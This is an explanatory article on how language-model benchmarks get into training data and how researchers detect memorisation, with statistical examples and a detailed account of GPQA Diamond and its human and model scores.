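# Benchmarks that resist memorisation and what they show about novel reasoning in language models

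## What it means to memorise a test, and how a test can guard against it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a way to check the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and published benchmarks tend to end up in those collections. Researchers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a model worked out a correct answer or reproduced it from training text that contained the same question or a very similar one.

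Several benchmarks are designed to remove that ambiguity. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that a web search does not answer, FrontierMath's mathematics problems are unpublished, and each visual puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 follows its own rule.

### How test questions get into a model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, developers run the network over text from across the internet, compare its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjust the weights to make that word slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. In post-training, developers then refine the model on chosen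 examples and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's check, such as code that runs.

Training does not separate general skill from particular answers. Training on a page of worked algebra may make the network better at algebra, better at reproducing that page, or both, and either change reduces the prediction error. Whatever the network retains is spread across billions of numerical weights, so nobody can look up whether a given exam question is in there.

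Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes. A developer's web crawler may pick up the benchmark's own files, or it may pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions. The question-and-answer collections that developers use in post-training may contain similar items. Some developers may also include test items on purpose, to climb a leaderboard. Restricting access to the original files is of limited help, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into forums, code repositories and derived datasets. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even access-controlled benchmarks can enter training data indirectly, for instance when a developer trains one model on the outputs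 of another.

Outsiders rarely see contamination happen, since most developers neither track nor disclose it. Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers publish their training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched that data and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team had tried to filter out test questions, and has since fixed the error. There is no reason to think the team is more careless than other developers, whose training data is usually harder to inspect.

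### Recall, near copies and novel problems

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, divides the possibilities in two: memorisation replays learned patterns, while reasoning applies general rules to build an answer step by step. That is a fair start, but two boxes are too few. Take a small problem: in how many ways can five people sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together? (The answer is 12: there are 24 seatings in all, and the pair sit side by side in 12 of them.)

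If the training data contained this question, the model can output "12" from memory. That is *recall*, and it needs no grasp of counting. Suppose instead the data contained the same exercise with seven guests and a worked solution that counts every seating, then subtracts those in which the pair are neighbours. The answer to that exercise, 480, is wrong here, but the same method works. The seven-guest exercise is a *near copy*, meaning training material that differs from the test item in detail but can be solved by the same method. If nothing in the data showed how to handle such a constraint, the model would have to work out a method itself. Only then is the question a *novel problem*, one whose solution, and ideally whose type, was absent from training.

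Near copies are the main problem, because they are common and hard to find. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever the wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, using software to find the passages closest in meaning to each test question and a second language model to judge whether the pairs matched. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did about 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers' usual filters look for shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

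The same group then measured how such material affects scores. They split MuSR, a test of reasoning over short stories, in half and wrote near copies of the questions in one half only. They mixed 500 of these copies into a training set of 10,000 examples, a proportion based on the rate in Olmo's real data. Three small models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the copies. Keeping half the questions hidden therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because training on near copies of the visible half also raises scores on the hidden half.

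Whether that gain is a fault depends on whether it extends beyond the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation when it doesn't, and for MuSR, scores on the related test they used as a check mostly did not change. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because Olmo 3 already scored close to chance on that test. Near copies of MBPP exercises, however, raised the score on a different programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks much like learning to program.

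Other experiments also show that memory and reasoning are hard to separate. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced which training documents most influenced the answers of two models. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematics problems, the same documents influenced answers to different questions of the same type, and they often showed how to do the calculation in a formula or in code, so the models were drawing on a method rather than recalling an answer. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on a set of logic puzzles memorised them heavily while their accuracy on new puzzles kept rising. A model can therefore memorise examples and learn to reason from them at the same time. This means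 that a benchmark that excludes recall rules out only the simplest explanation of a high score. To test novel reasoning, it must also exclude near copies of problems in the training data.

### What contamination does to a score

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a share *m* of a benchmark's answers is recalled, always correctly, and the model solves each of the remaining questions with probability *p*. The observed score is then

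observed score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*

If a model can solve half the questions without memorisation (*p* = 50%) and has memorised the answers to 20% of them (*m* = 20%), it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

The inflation is *m*(1 − *p*), so it is larger for weaker models. If 20% of the answers are recalled, a model that can solve 5% of the questions scores 24%, almost five times its true level, while one that can solve 90% scores 92%. Recall therefore distorts results most when a benchmark is new, because scores are low and small gains can look like a breakthrough.

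Rearranging the formula gives the true ability, *p* = (score − *m*)/(1 − *m*), but hardly anyone knows *m*. The formula also holds only if the recalled questions are as hard as the rest. In the worked example, the score would stay at 50% if the model could have solved all the recalled questions anyway, and would reach 70% if it would have failed them all. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near copies in the data. If recall follows the same pattern, the true inflation is towards the lower end of this range.

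Near copies raise *p* rather than *m*, including on questions the model has never seen, so correcting for recalled answers does not remove that gain.

### Six defences and their loopholes

Benchmark designers have tried to keep *m* at zero, and some have also tried to keep out near copies, but none of their methods is completely effective.

| Defence | How it works | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Only the testers hold the questions | A company's model has to receive the questions in order to answer them, and published samples give away the style |
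| Search-resistant questions | A determined web search does not turn up the answer | Once published, the questions and answers are web pages themselves |
| A new rule per task | The solution to one puzzle does not solve the next | The format and the building blocks of the rules repeat, so practice on similar puzzles helps |
| Fresh questions | Authors write them after the model's training data ends | They go stale with the next model, and may resemble older questions |
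| Rewritten questions | Testers change the names, numbers or wording of a known question | The old method still works, and the change may make the question harder or easier |
| Open problems | Nobody has an answer to leak | They are few and hard to grade, and the literature may already hold many of the steps |

Secrecy, which seems the strongest of these defences, comes in degrees. The team behind ARC-AGI-2 keeps one set of puzzles solely on its competition machines and sends a second set to commercial models through their makers' interfaces. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge some risk that the second set will leak. They also argue that even a perfectly secret test can become less effective if its questions are too similar to public ones on which a model has trained.

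Rewriting has a related weakness. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, cites experiments in which training on masked or otherwise altered test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean material of the same kind. If training on an altered copy helps with the original question, training on the original probably helps with an altered copy. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that their makers refresh continuously or that draw questions at random from a growing pool, though they say only that these are harder to duplicate.

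### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

All of these defences address leaked questions, but in 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that there is a deeper problem, which would remain even if no question ever leaked. A developer can usually get a high score at a task by using more training data for it or by building more knowledge of it into the program. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs Chollet's puzzle tests, still argues that unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge lets a developer "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalises by itself. For example, a program's ability to beat every human at chess reflects a great deal of work on chess and is poor evidence of how the program would do at a newly invented game.

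Chollet's remedy was to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking three things into account. *Priors* are what the system brings to a task before any practice, such as rules written by a programmer or, in people, an inborn sense that the world consists of separate objects. *Experience* is the practice or data that the system gets. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test differs from that practice. It is close to zero when the test repeats the practice and large when the test requires something the practice didn't cover. Roughly, a system earns more credit for reaching a skill when the generalisation difficulty was high, and less when it needed a lot of priors and experience.

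Two students who both score 90% in a Portuguese exam have the same skill. If one grew up speaking Spanish and took lessons for five years, while the other started last spring with only English, most people would see the score as stronger evidence of the second student's talent for languages. Chollet's measure makes that judgement explicit by accounting for what a learner already knew and how much practice they had.

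This measure is hard to apply to a language model, though, because nobody can say how much of the several trillion words it was trained on counts as experience of a particular kind of puzzle. The practical solution is to design tasks for which very little of that text should count, so Chollet made puzzles that need no language or facts about the world.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, questions whether this definition covers the whole everyday notion of intelligence, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a more practical objection to their own work: if developers can bring every common task within the range of the training data, it may hardly matter whether the system generalises beyond it. Someone who wants a program debugged can benefit from the system's skill even if it comes from training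 on similar tasks. They answer that developers should then be open about taking this approach, and that even very good coverage may not be equivalent to handling something truly new. The objection concerns how useful a model is and leaves open whether a given score reflects new reasoning, which is the question Chollet's measure was meant to address.

### What else goes into a score

A benchmark result also depends on how the model ran. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The computing power used while answering, called *test-time compute*, can vary enormously for a single question. Chollet and colleagues describe one puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

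The *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its memory and runs its tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent, a model that acts over many steps, measures the harness and the model together. A better score may therefore come from a better harness around the same model.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard way to estimate it. The model generates *n* answers to a problem, of which *c* are correct, and the estimate for that problem is the chance that a random *k* of the *n* answers include at least one correct one.

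pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the benchmark's score is the average over all problems. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% but pass@5 is 78%. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the method requires independent attempts, so it does not cover a model that sees its failures and tries again. More attempts also raise the score for guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random choice gets 25% at pass@1 and 94% at pass@10.

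Finally, chance affects any score, because the questions are a sample of those that the authors might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for questions marked right or wrong is

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

where *s* is the score and *n* now stands for the number of questions. The true value should lie within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time. For a score of 60% on 100 questions the standard error is 4.9 points, giving a range of roughly 50% to 70%, so the ten points of inflation in the earlier example would be hard to tell from luck. With 2,500 questions the range narrows to between 58% and 62%. But if a fifth of the answers were recalled, the true ability is still 50%, and the larger test has produced a more precise wrong number.

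The formula also treats every question as independent. When questions are related, such as several about one passage, each adds less information than an independent question would. On one reading test, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the one the formula gives. It is best to compare two models on the same test question by question, because this removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 20 out of 20, even though the model could still get another question wrong.

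## Checking for memorisation with rewritten and newly written questions

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can check for memorisation by comparing the model's scores on a benchmark's original questions and on new ones. The new questions are of the same kind and difficulty but cannot have been in the training data. If the model does clearly worse on them, memorisation probably raised its original score.

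The gap between a model's scores on the original and new questions is the amount that recall adds, *m*(1 − *p*), where *m* is the share of the original answers that the model recalls and *p* is its chance of solving any other question. Dividing the gap by the share of new questions that the model gets wrong therefore gives an estimate of *m*. If a model scores 70% on the originals and 60% on the new questions, it has recalled about 10/40, or 25%, of the original answers.

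### When a gap is evidence of memorisation

A lower score on the new questions suggests memorisation only if they are as hard as the old ones and the prompt and marking are the same. If the new questions are harder, even a model that has memorised nothing will score lower on them, and if they are easier, they can hide the effect of memorisation.

There must be enough questions too, because the gap carries the random error of both scores. When the two sets contain unrelated questions, its standard error is

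standard error = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*₁ + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*n*₂)

where *s*₁ and *n*₁ are the score and the number of questions for the original set, and *s*₂ and *n*₂ are those for the new one. Take Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found that it scored 56.6% on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and 50.4% on 1,205 new ones. The standard error is 2.0 points, so a gap of about 6 points is more than three times what chance typically produces. It suggests that Phi-2 recalled roughly one answer in eight. With only 100 questions in each set, the standard error would be 7 points and the same gap could easily be luck.

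Equal scores on GSM8K and the new questions are weak evidence that a strong model never saw the test, because the gap that memorisation would produce shrinks as *p* approaches 100%. GPT-4 scored 92.3% on the new questions, so even if it had memorised a fifth of GSM8K, its expected gap would be only 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1.

The comparison also misses training on near copies, which raises both scores and leaves the gap unchanged.

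### New school problems matched to GSM8K

OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, and by 2024 it had circulated so widely that contamination was likely. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI paid people to write a replacement, GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the answers disagreed.

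The team took unusual care to check that GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two old models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but they are weak models that solve few problems of either kind.

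The largest falls were from 43.7% to 35.7% for Yi-6B-Chat and from 82.6% to 75.4% for a Mistral model with extra mathematics training. Scores fell at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral's largest model barely changed or did slightly better on the new problems.

Of the 63 models in the main results, 17 scored lower on the new problems by more than two standard errors, where chance would produce one or two. The paper labels its p-values two-tailed, but they match a one-tailed test, which would add five borderline cases. The overall pattern is therefore reliable, but the gap for any single model is less so. Under a different prompt, the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and DeepSeek's mathematics model went from scoring 3 points higher on the new problems to 6 points lower.

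Memorised test questions explain only some of this. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K, on the assumption that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. That probability was only loosely correlated with the gap (a rank correlation of 0.36). The Mistral model with the 7-point fall assigned the text a fairly low probability. Llemma, an open mathematics model, showed hardly any gap, although its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores best on it.

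Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 got half of them right, about as many as a model 25 times its size, so its original score overstated a real ability.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. This is less work than writing a thousand problems by hand. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test.

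Scores varied from version to version, with a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the spread, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. The drop in scores was clearest for small models such as Gemma 2 9B and the Phi-3 series, and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

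The paper's most famous variant, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. For the main models tested, it did not recover when the prompt contained eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

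Statisticians soon found problems with these results. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, pointed out that the variation between versions was no larger than chance predicts. Llama 3 8B scored 74% on the 100 original questions. A model with a true score of 74% will usually get between 65% and 83% on a 100-question test, and Llama 3 8B's scores on the 50 versions ranged from about 69% to 81%.

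The rewritten problems may also have been harder. The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as their example draws the total number of toys from 100 to 500, where the original problem has 62, and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, where the original has 14. An estimate in ICLR Blogposts is that these larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop of 4.5 points, compared with the model's whole fall of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B the effect was under one point. This is one template out of 100, so it doesn't settle how much of the general decline came from arithmetic, but it does show that the two sets were not perfectly matched. All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so easier numbers in those would push every model's results the same way, which makes "21 of 25" weaker evidence than it seems.

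A different weakness of GSM-NoOp is that some of its supposedly irrelevant clauses may be relevant. Apple did not release the dataset, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new clauses in the same style. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 again lost many points. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the new clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

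Progress since 2024 can't explain why GPT-4o now did well, because this was a version of the same model that had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in Apple's test. The more likely reason is that it had been treating the extra clause as information that the questioner meant it to use. That is reasonable for a sentence such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which leaves two prices to choose from, but not for the kiwi problem, where the smaller kiwis still count towards the total.

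The filter relied on a language model to judge which clauses were irrelevant, so it may have removed exactly those that mislead language models. Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two agreed only loosely, but the fall was close to zero with either selection. A test with 117 questions could miss a fall of a few points, but is very unlikely to miss one of 30 points. The original result is therefore no longer good evidence that strong models fail to reason about school arithmetic.

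### Finishing a question from its opening

Comparing scores on old and new questions can't rule out that the new ones were harder. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this uncertainty by showing models the first 60% of a problem and letting them continue it. A model that wasn't trained on the problem has no reliable way to reproduce the remaining text, however good it is at mathematics.

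Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was shown only part of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set, the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Its completion rate also differed by year within a single competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where it completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025.

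This is about the most direct evidence of memorisation available without the training data. It does not show that Qwen is bad at mathematics, and Wu and colleagues found that it did better than Llama on new arithmetic problems. A failure to complete questions would be less informative, because a model may remember a problem's solution but not its wording.

The finding mattered because many researchers were using Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 to study reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Several papers had reported large gains from very little feedback, and some from random or wrong rewards. If that were generally true, training could improve a model's reasoning without telling it which answers are right.

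Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, where random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score but did little or nothing for Llama's. The base Qwen model did much worse when its input was formatted as a chat, and some of the gain came from learning to handle that format.

They then generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, which were too new and too random to be in any training data, and trained the models on those with 5 and 10 steps. Only correct rewards steadily improved the models. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made the Qwen model collapse.

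They attribute this to the training method, which limits how far one update can move the probability of each token. In their example, an update can raise or lower a probability by at most 20% of its old value. A token at 50% must therefore stay between 40% and 60%, and random increases and decreases roughly cancel out. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so the limit doesn't restrict increases. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which on MATH-500 included memorised answers.

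The two tests differ in more than the novelty of their problems. Long arithmetic is a different kind of task from competition problems, and only the arithmetic test gave partial credit for close answers. An earlier explanation, that random rewards bring out Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code, could still explain some of the gain. But claims about reinforcement learning that rest only on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 are now hard to accept without a check on newer problems or other models.

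### Automatic rewriting of harder benchmarks

Hand-written templates had mostly covered easier problems. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of templates for competition mathematics. GPT-5 reads an original problem and writes a template with blanks, a program that picks valid values for them, and a program that computes the answer. The answer program must reproduce the known answer when given the original values. Ordinary code can then produce any number of new versions at almost no cost. Experts checked all 220 competition-level items in the main comparison and accepted every one.

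Sixteen models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each question five times. Beyond-AIME, in the table below, is a set of 100 problems that are at least as hard as the hardest AIME problems but much less widely used.

| Benchmark | Average on originals | Average on new versions | Change in points | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
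| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.27% | 79.42% | +0.15 | 7 of 16 |

Rewriting does not seem to make problems harder in general, since scores on Beyond-AIME, a hard benchmark, barely changed after the same process. The drop appears only for the two AIME years, and it is twice as large for the year that had been public longer. The same order held when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 did the rewriting. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with specific AIME problems. Familiarity also distorted the ranking. After rewriting, GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place on AIME 2024 to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points.

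Some mistakes are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid, then treated a 1 × 2 version as if the grid were a 2 × 2 square. The new version is smaller, so extra difficulty can't be the reason. Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed with a 12-sided figure. That version requires more cases, so a person who had never seen the original might fail too. AIME answers are also always whole numbers below 1,000, which gives any solver a useful check, but one of the rewritten problems has the answer 11,748.

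Each AIME year has only 30 problems, which limits precision more than the published error bars suggest. Cheng and colleagues give a 95% range of 11.4 to 17.0 points for the fall on AIME 2024, but this range reflects differences between the 16 models, all of which answered the same problems. A different 30 problems might have given a different average. If the fall varied across problems with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 5.5 points for each year and 7.7 for the difference between the years, which is as large as the difference they observed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns about error bars that are too narrow on tests this small. A fall of 14 points would still be distinguishable from zero, but the claim that scores fell twice as far on the older year is less certain. As a better test, Cheng and colleagues propose rewriting both an old set of problems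 and a set published after every model's training ended, then checking whether scores fall only on the old set.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed level, with no model falling by more than 2.3 points on the 871 variants of the 198 original questions. By the gap formula, scores would have fallen by about 4 points if the models had recalled a fifth of the original answers outright and the variants were equally hard. This counts against heavy word-for-word recall, but the evidence is weaker than the mathematics results. No program can compute the answer to a conceptual science question, so language models checked the answers to the variants, and Cheng and colleagues do not use this benchmark to measure familiarity.

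Even a perfect set of variants would leave much memorisation undetected. If a question depends on one obscure fact, a model that learned the fact from a page discussing the original can also use it to answer a reworded version. In mathematics, the new versions deliberately keep the original calculation, so a model that learned the method from a published solution would pass both. Stable scores after rewriting show that a model can apply what it knows to new values or wording, but not that it could have found the method by itself.

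### Mistakes that memorisation does not explain

A model can also fail a rewritten question because it is unreliable, and it might have failed the original on another try. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent mistakes. If a test counts a question as solved only when the model is right five times in a row, across repeats and close variants, the score drops to 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

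That drop can occur without memorisation, even though it resembles the gap between scores on original and rewritten questions. Pass@k moves in the opposite direction, rising with each extra attempt.

Distinguishing unreliability from memorisation requires looking at which questions a model gets wrong. An unreliable model sometimes fails when asked exactly the same question again, whereas a model that depends on memory should pass the original every time and fail mainly on the variants. A single figure that combines repeats and variants can't separate these patterns, so it measures consistency and is poor evidence of contamination.

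## Science questions that a web search does not answer (GPQA Diamond)

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. David Rein and seven co-authors published it in 2023. They called it Google-proof because skilled people from other fields got most of the questions wrong, even with unrestricted access to the web. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that passed the strictest checks.

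### How experts wrote and checked the questions

One of GPQA's authors describes the procedure in an NYU blog post. Experts wrote questions in their own field, spending about half an hour on each. A second expert in the field tried to answer each question and commented on it, the writer revised it once, and a third expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it with web access. The budget allowed them 20 minutes each, but they spent over 35 on average, partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000.

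A question qualifies for Diamond only if both experts chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. At most one of the three non-experts may also have answered correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the leaderboard of a company that tests models independently.

The non-expert filter is fairly loose. If half of all non-experts could find the answer to a question, it would still have a 50% chance of passing, because the filter allows one of three non-experts to answer correctly. A few Diamond questions may therefore be easier to look up than the name suggests.

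### What the human scores measure

Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that non-experts answered 34% correctly, which is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

The 65% expert score often appears next to model scores on Diamond, but according to the NYU post, it comes from all the questions the writers submitted, before any filtering. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent leaderboard, instead presents it as the expert score on the 198 Diamond questions.

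The GPQA team also calculated a higher figure, 74%, from the same answers. They read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's writer, the expert had explained their own mistake. A quarter of the missing 35 points is about 9, which raises 65% to 74%. The higher figure therefore includes experts who answered incorrectly but ended up supporting the official answer.

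Neither figure is a human score for Diamond, and the original experts can't supply one. They would score close to 100% because their correct answers were used to select the questions. The selection also means that the original non-experts can't have scored above 33%. A fair baseline needs people who weren't involved in the selection, and the result will depend on who they are and how much time they have.

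### Searching, memorising and reasoning

A question that is hard to answer by searching the web can still be easy to memorise. The non-experts' failures show that the answers were hard to find before GPQA existed, but the questions and answers have been on the web since 2023. Cheng and colleagues' results on rewritten versions of the questions are evidence against heavy word-for-word recall, but not against subtler kinds of memorisation.

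Even without contamination, a language model has already trained on a large amount of specialist text, which puts it in a very different position from a physicist who has half an hour to search for an answer in genetics. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, published by From the New World, therefore argues that Google-proof questions show information retrieval beyond what search engines offer, and that calling GPQA a reasoning test misrepresents it.

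Vals AI's results suggest that the questions require more than stored facts. Its leaderboard includes several models both with and without an extended reasoning mode, and most did better with it. Grok 4 Fast rose from 62% to 85% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 67% to 75%, although one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 82% to 77%. If the questions required only stored facts, extra reasoning should add little. This evidence is limited, though, because longer reasoning can also help a model recall a fact or rule out wrong options.

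### How much the four options help

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score is then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

so *k* = (score − 0.25)/0.75. The non-experts' 34% corresponds to knowing only 12% of the answers.

Options can also help a model that doesn't know the exact answer. In a sample question on the Vals AI page, two quantum states last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second, and the model must choose which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. A physicist would calculate that the shorter-lived state's energy is uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the option of 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is large enough. But a model can choose correctly without this calculation, because a larger difference is always easier to detect than a smaller one, so if exactly one option is right,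 it must be the largest.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Diamond questions without the answer options. Many of the questions make sense only with the options, so the team kept the 126 that two human graders judged to be specific enough and to have a single answer. Scores fell by over 20%, and the best of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, reached 60%. If the fall is in percentage points, random guessing alone can't explain it. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without options and picks at random on the rest would score 70% with them, not the 80% that a 20-point fall implies. To reach 80%, it would have to get half of the remaining questions right, as if it could usually eliminate two of the four options.

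The opposite experiment is to show a model the options and hide the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to answer this way, and it picked the right answer 39% of the time on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test where chance is 25%. On SuperGPQA, a larger set that other researchers wrote with help from language models, it scored 34% where chance is 10%. They report no such figure for GPQA, whose creators took explicit measures against this shortcut.

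A model that scores above chance in this experiment may be reasoning rather than using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling, in which case it has more or less answered the question.

### From 39% to 95% in three years

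GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, about what a model would score if it knew 19% of the answers and guessed the rest. Later models improved quickly, according to Vals AI's results.

| Model | Score | Share known if the rest are blind guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3% | 34% |
| o1 | 73.2% | 64% |
| o3 | 84.1% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 91.7% | 89% |
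| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 95.5% | 94% |

By September 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still led this leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.2% and Grok 4.6 at 94.7%. Vals AI has since archived the test and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis lists a slightly higher score, 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Developers' own GPQA Diamond scores are broadly reliable. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared published scores for eight leading models with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. GPT-5 scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% in Epoch AI's run. The comparison could miss a small exaggeration, because Epoch AI allowed for an error of 2 to 3 points. That error comes largely from the choice of questions, which was the same in both sets of runs, so the margin was wider than it needed to be. Six of the seven scores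 that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference across the seven was about one point, which is small compared with a rise of more than 50 points. The agreement is not evidence for or against contamination, since a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well in both runs.

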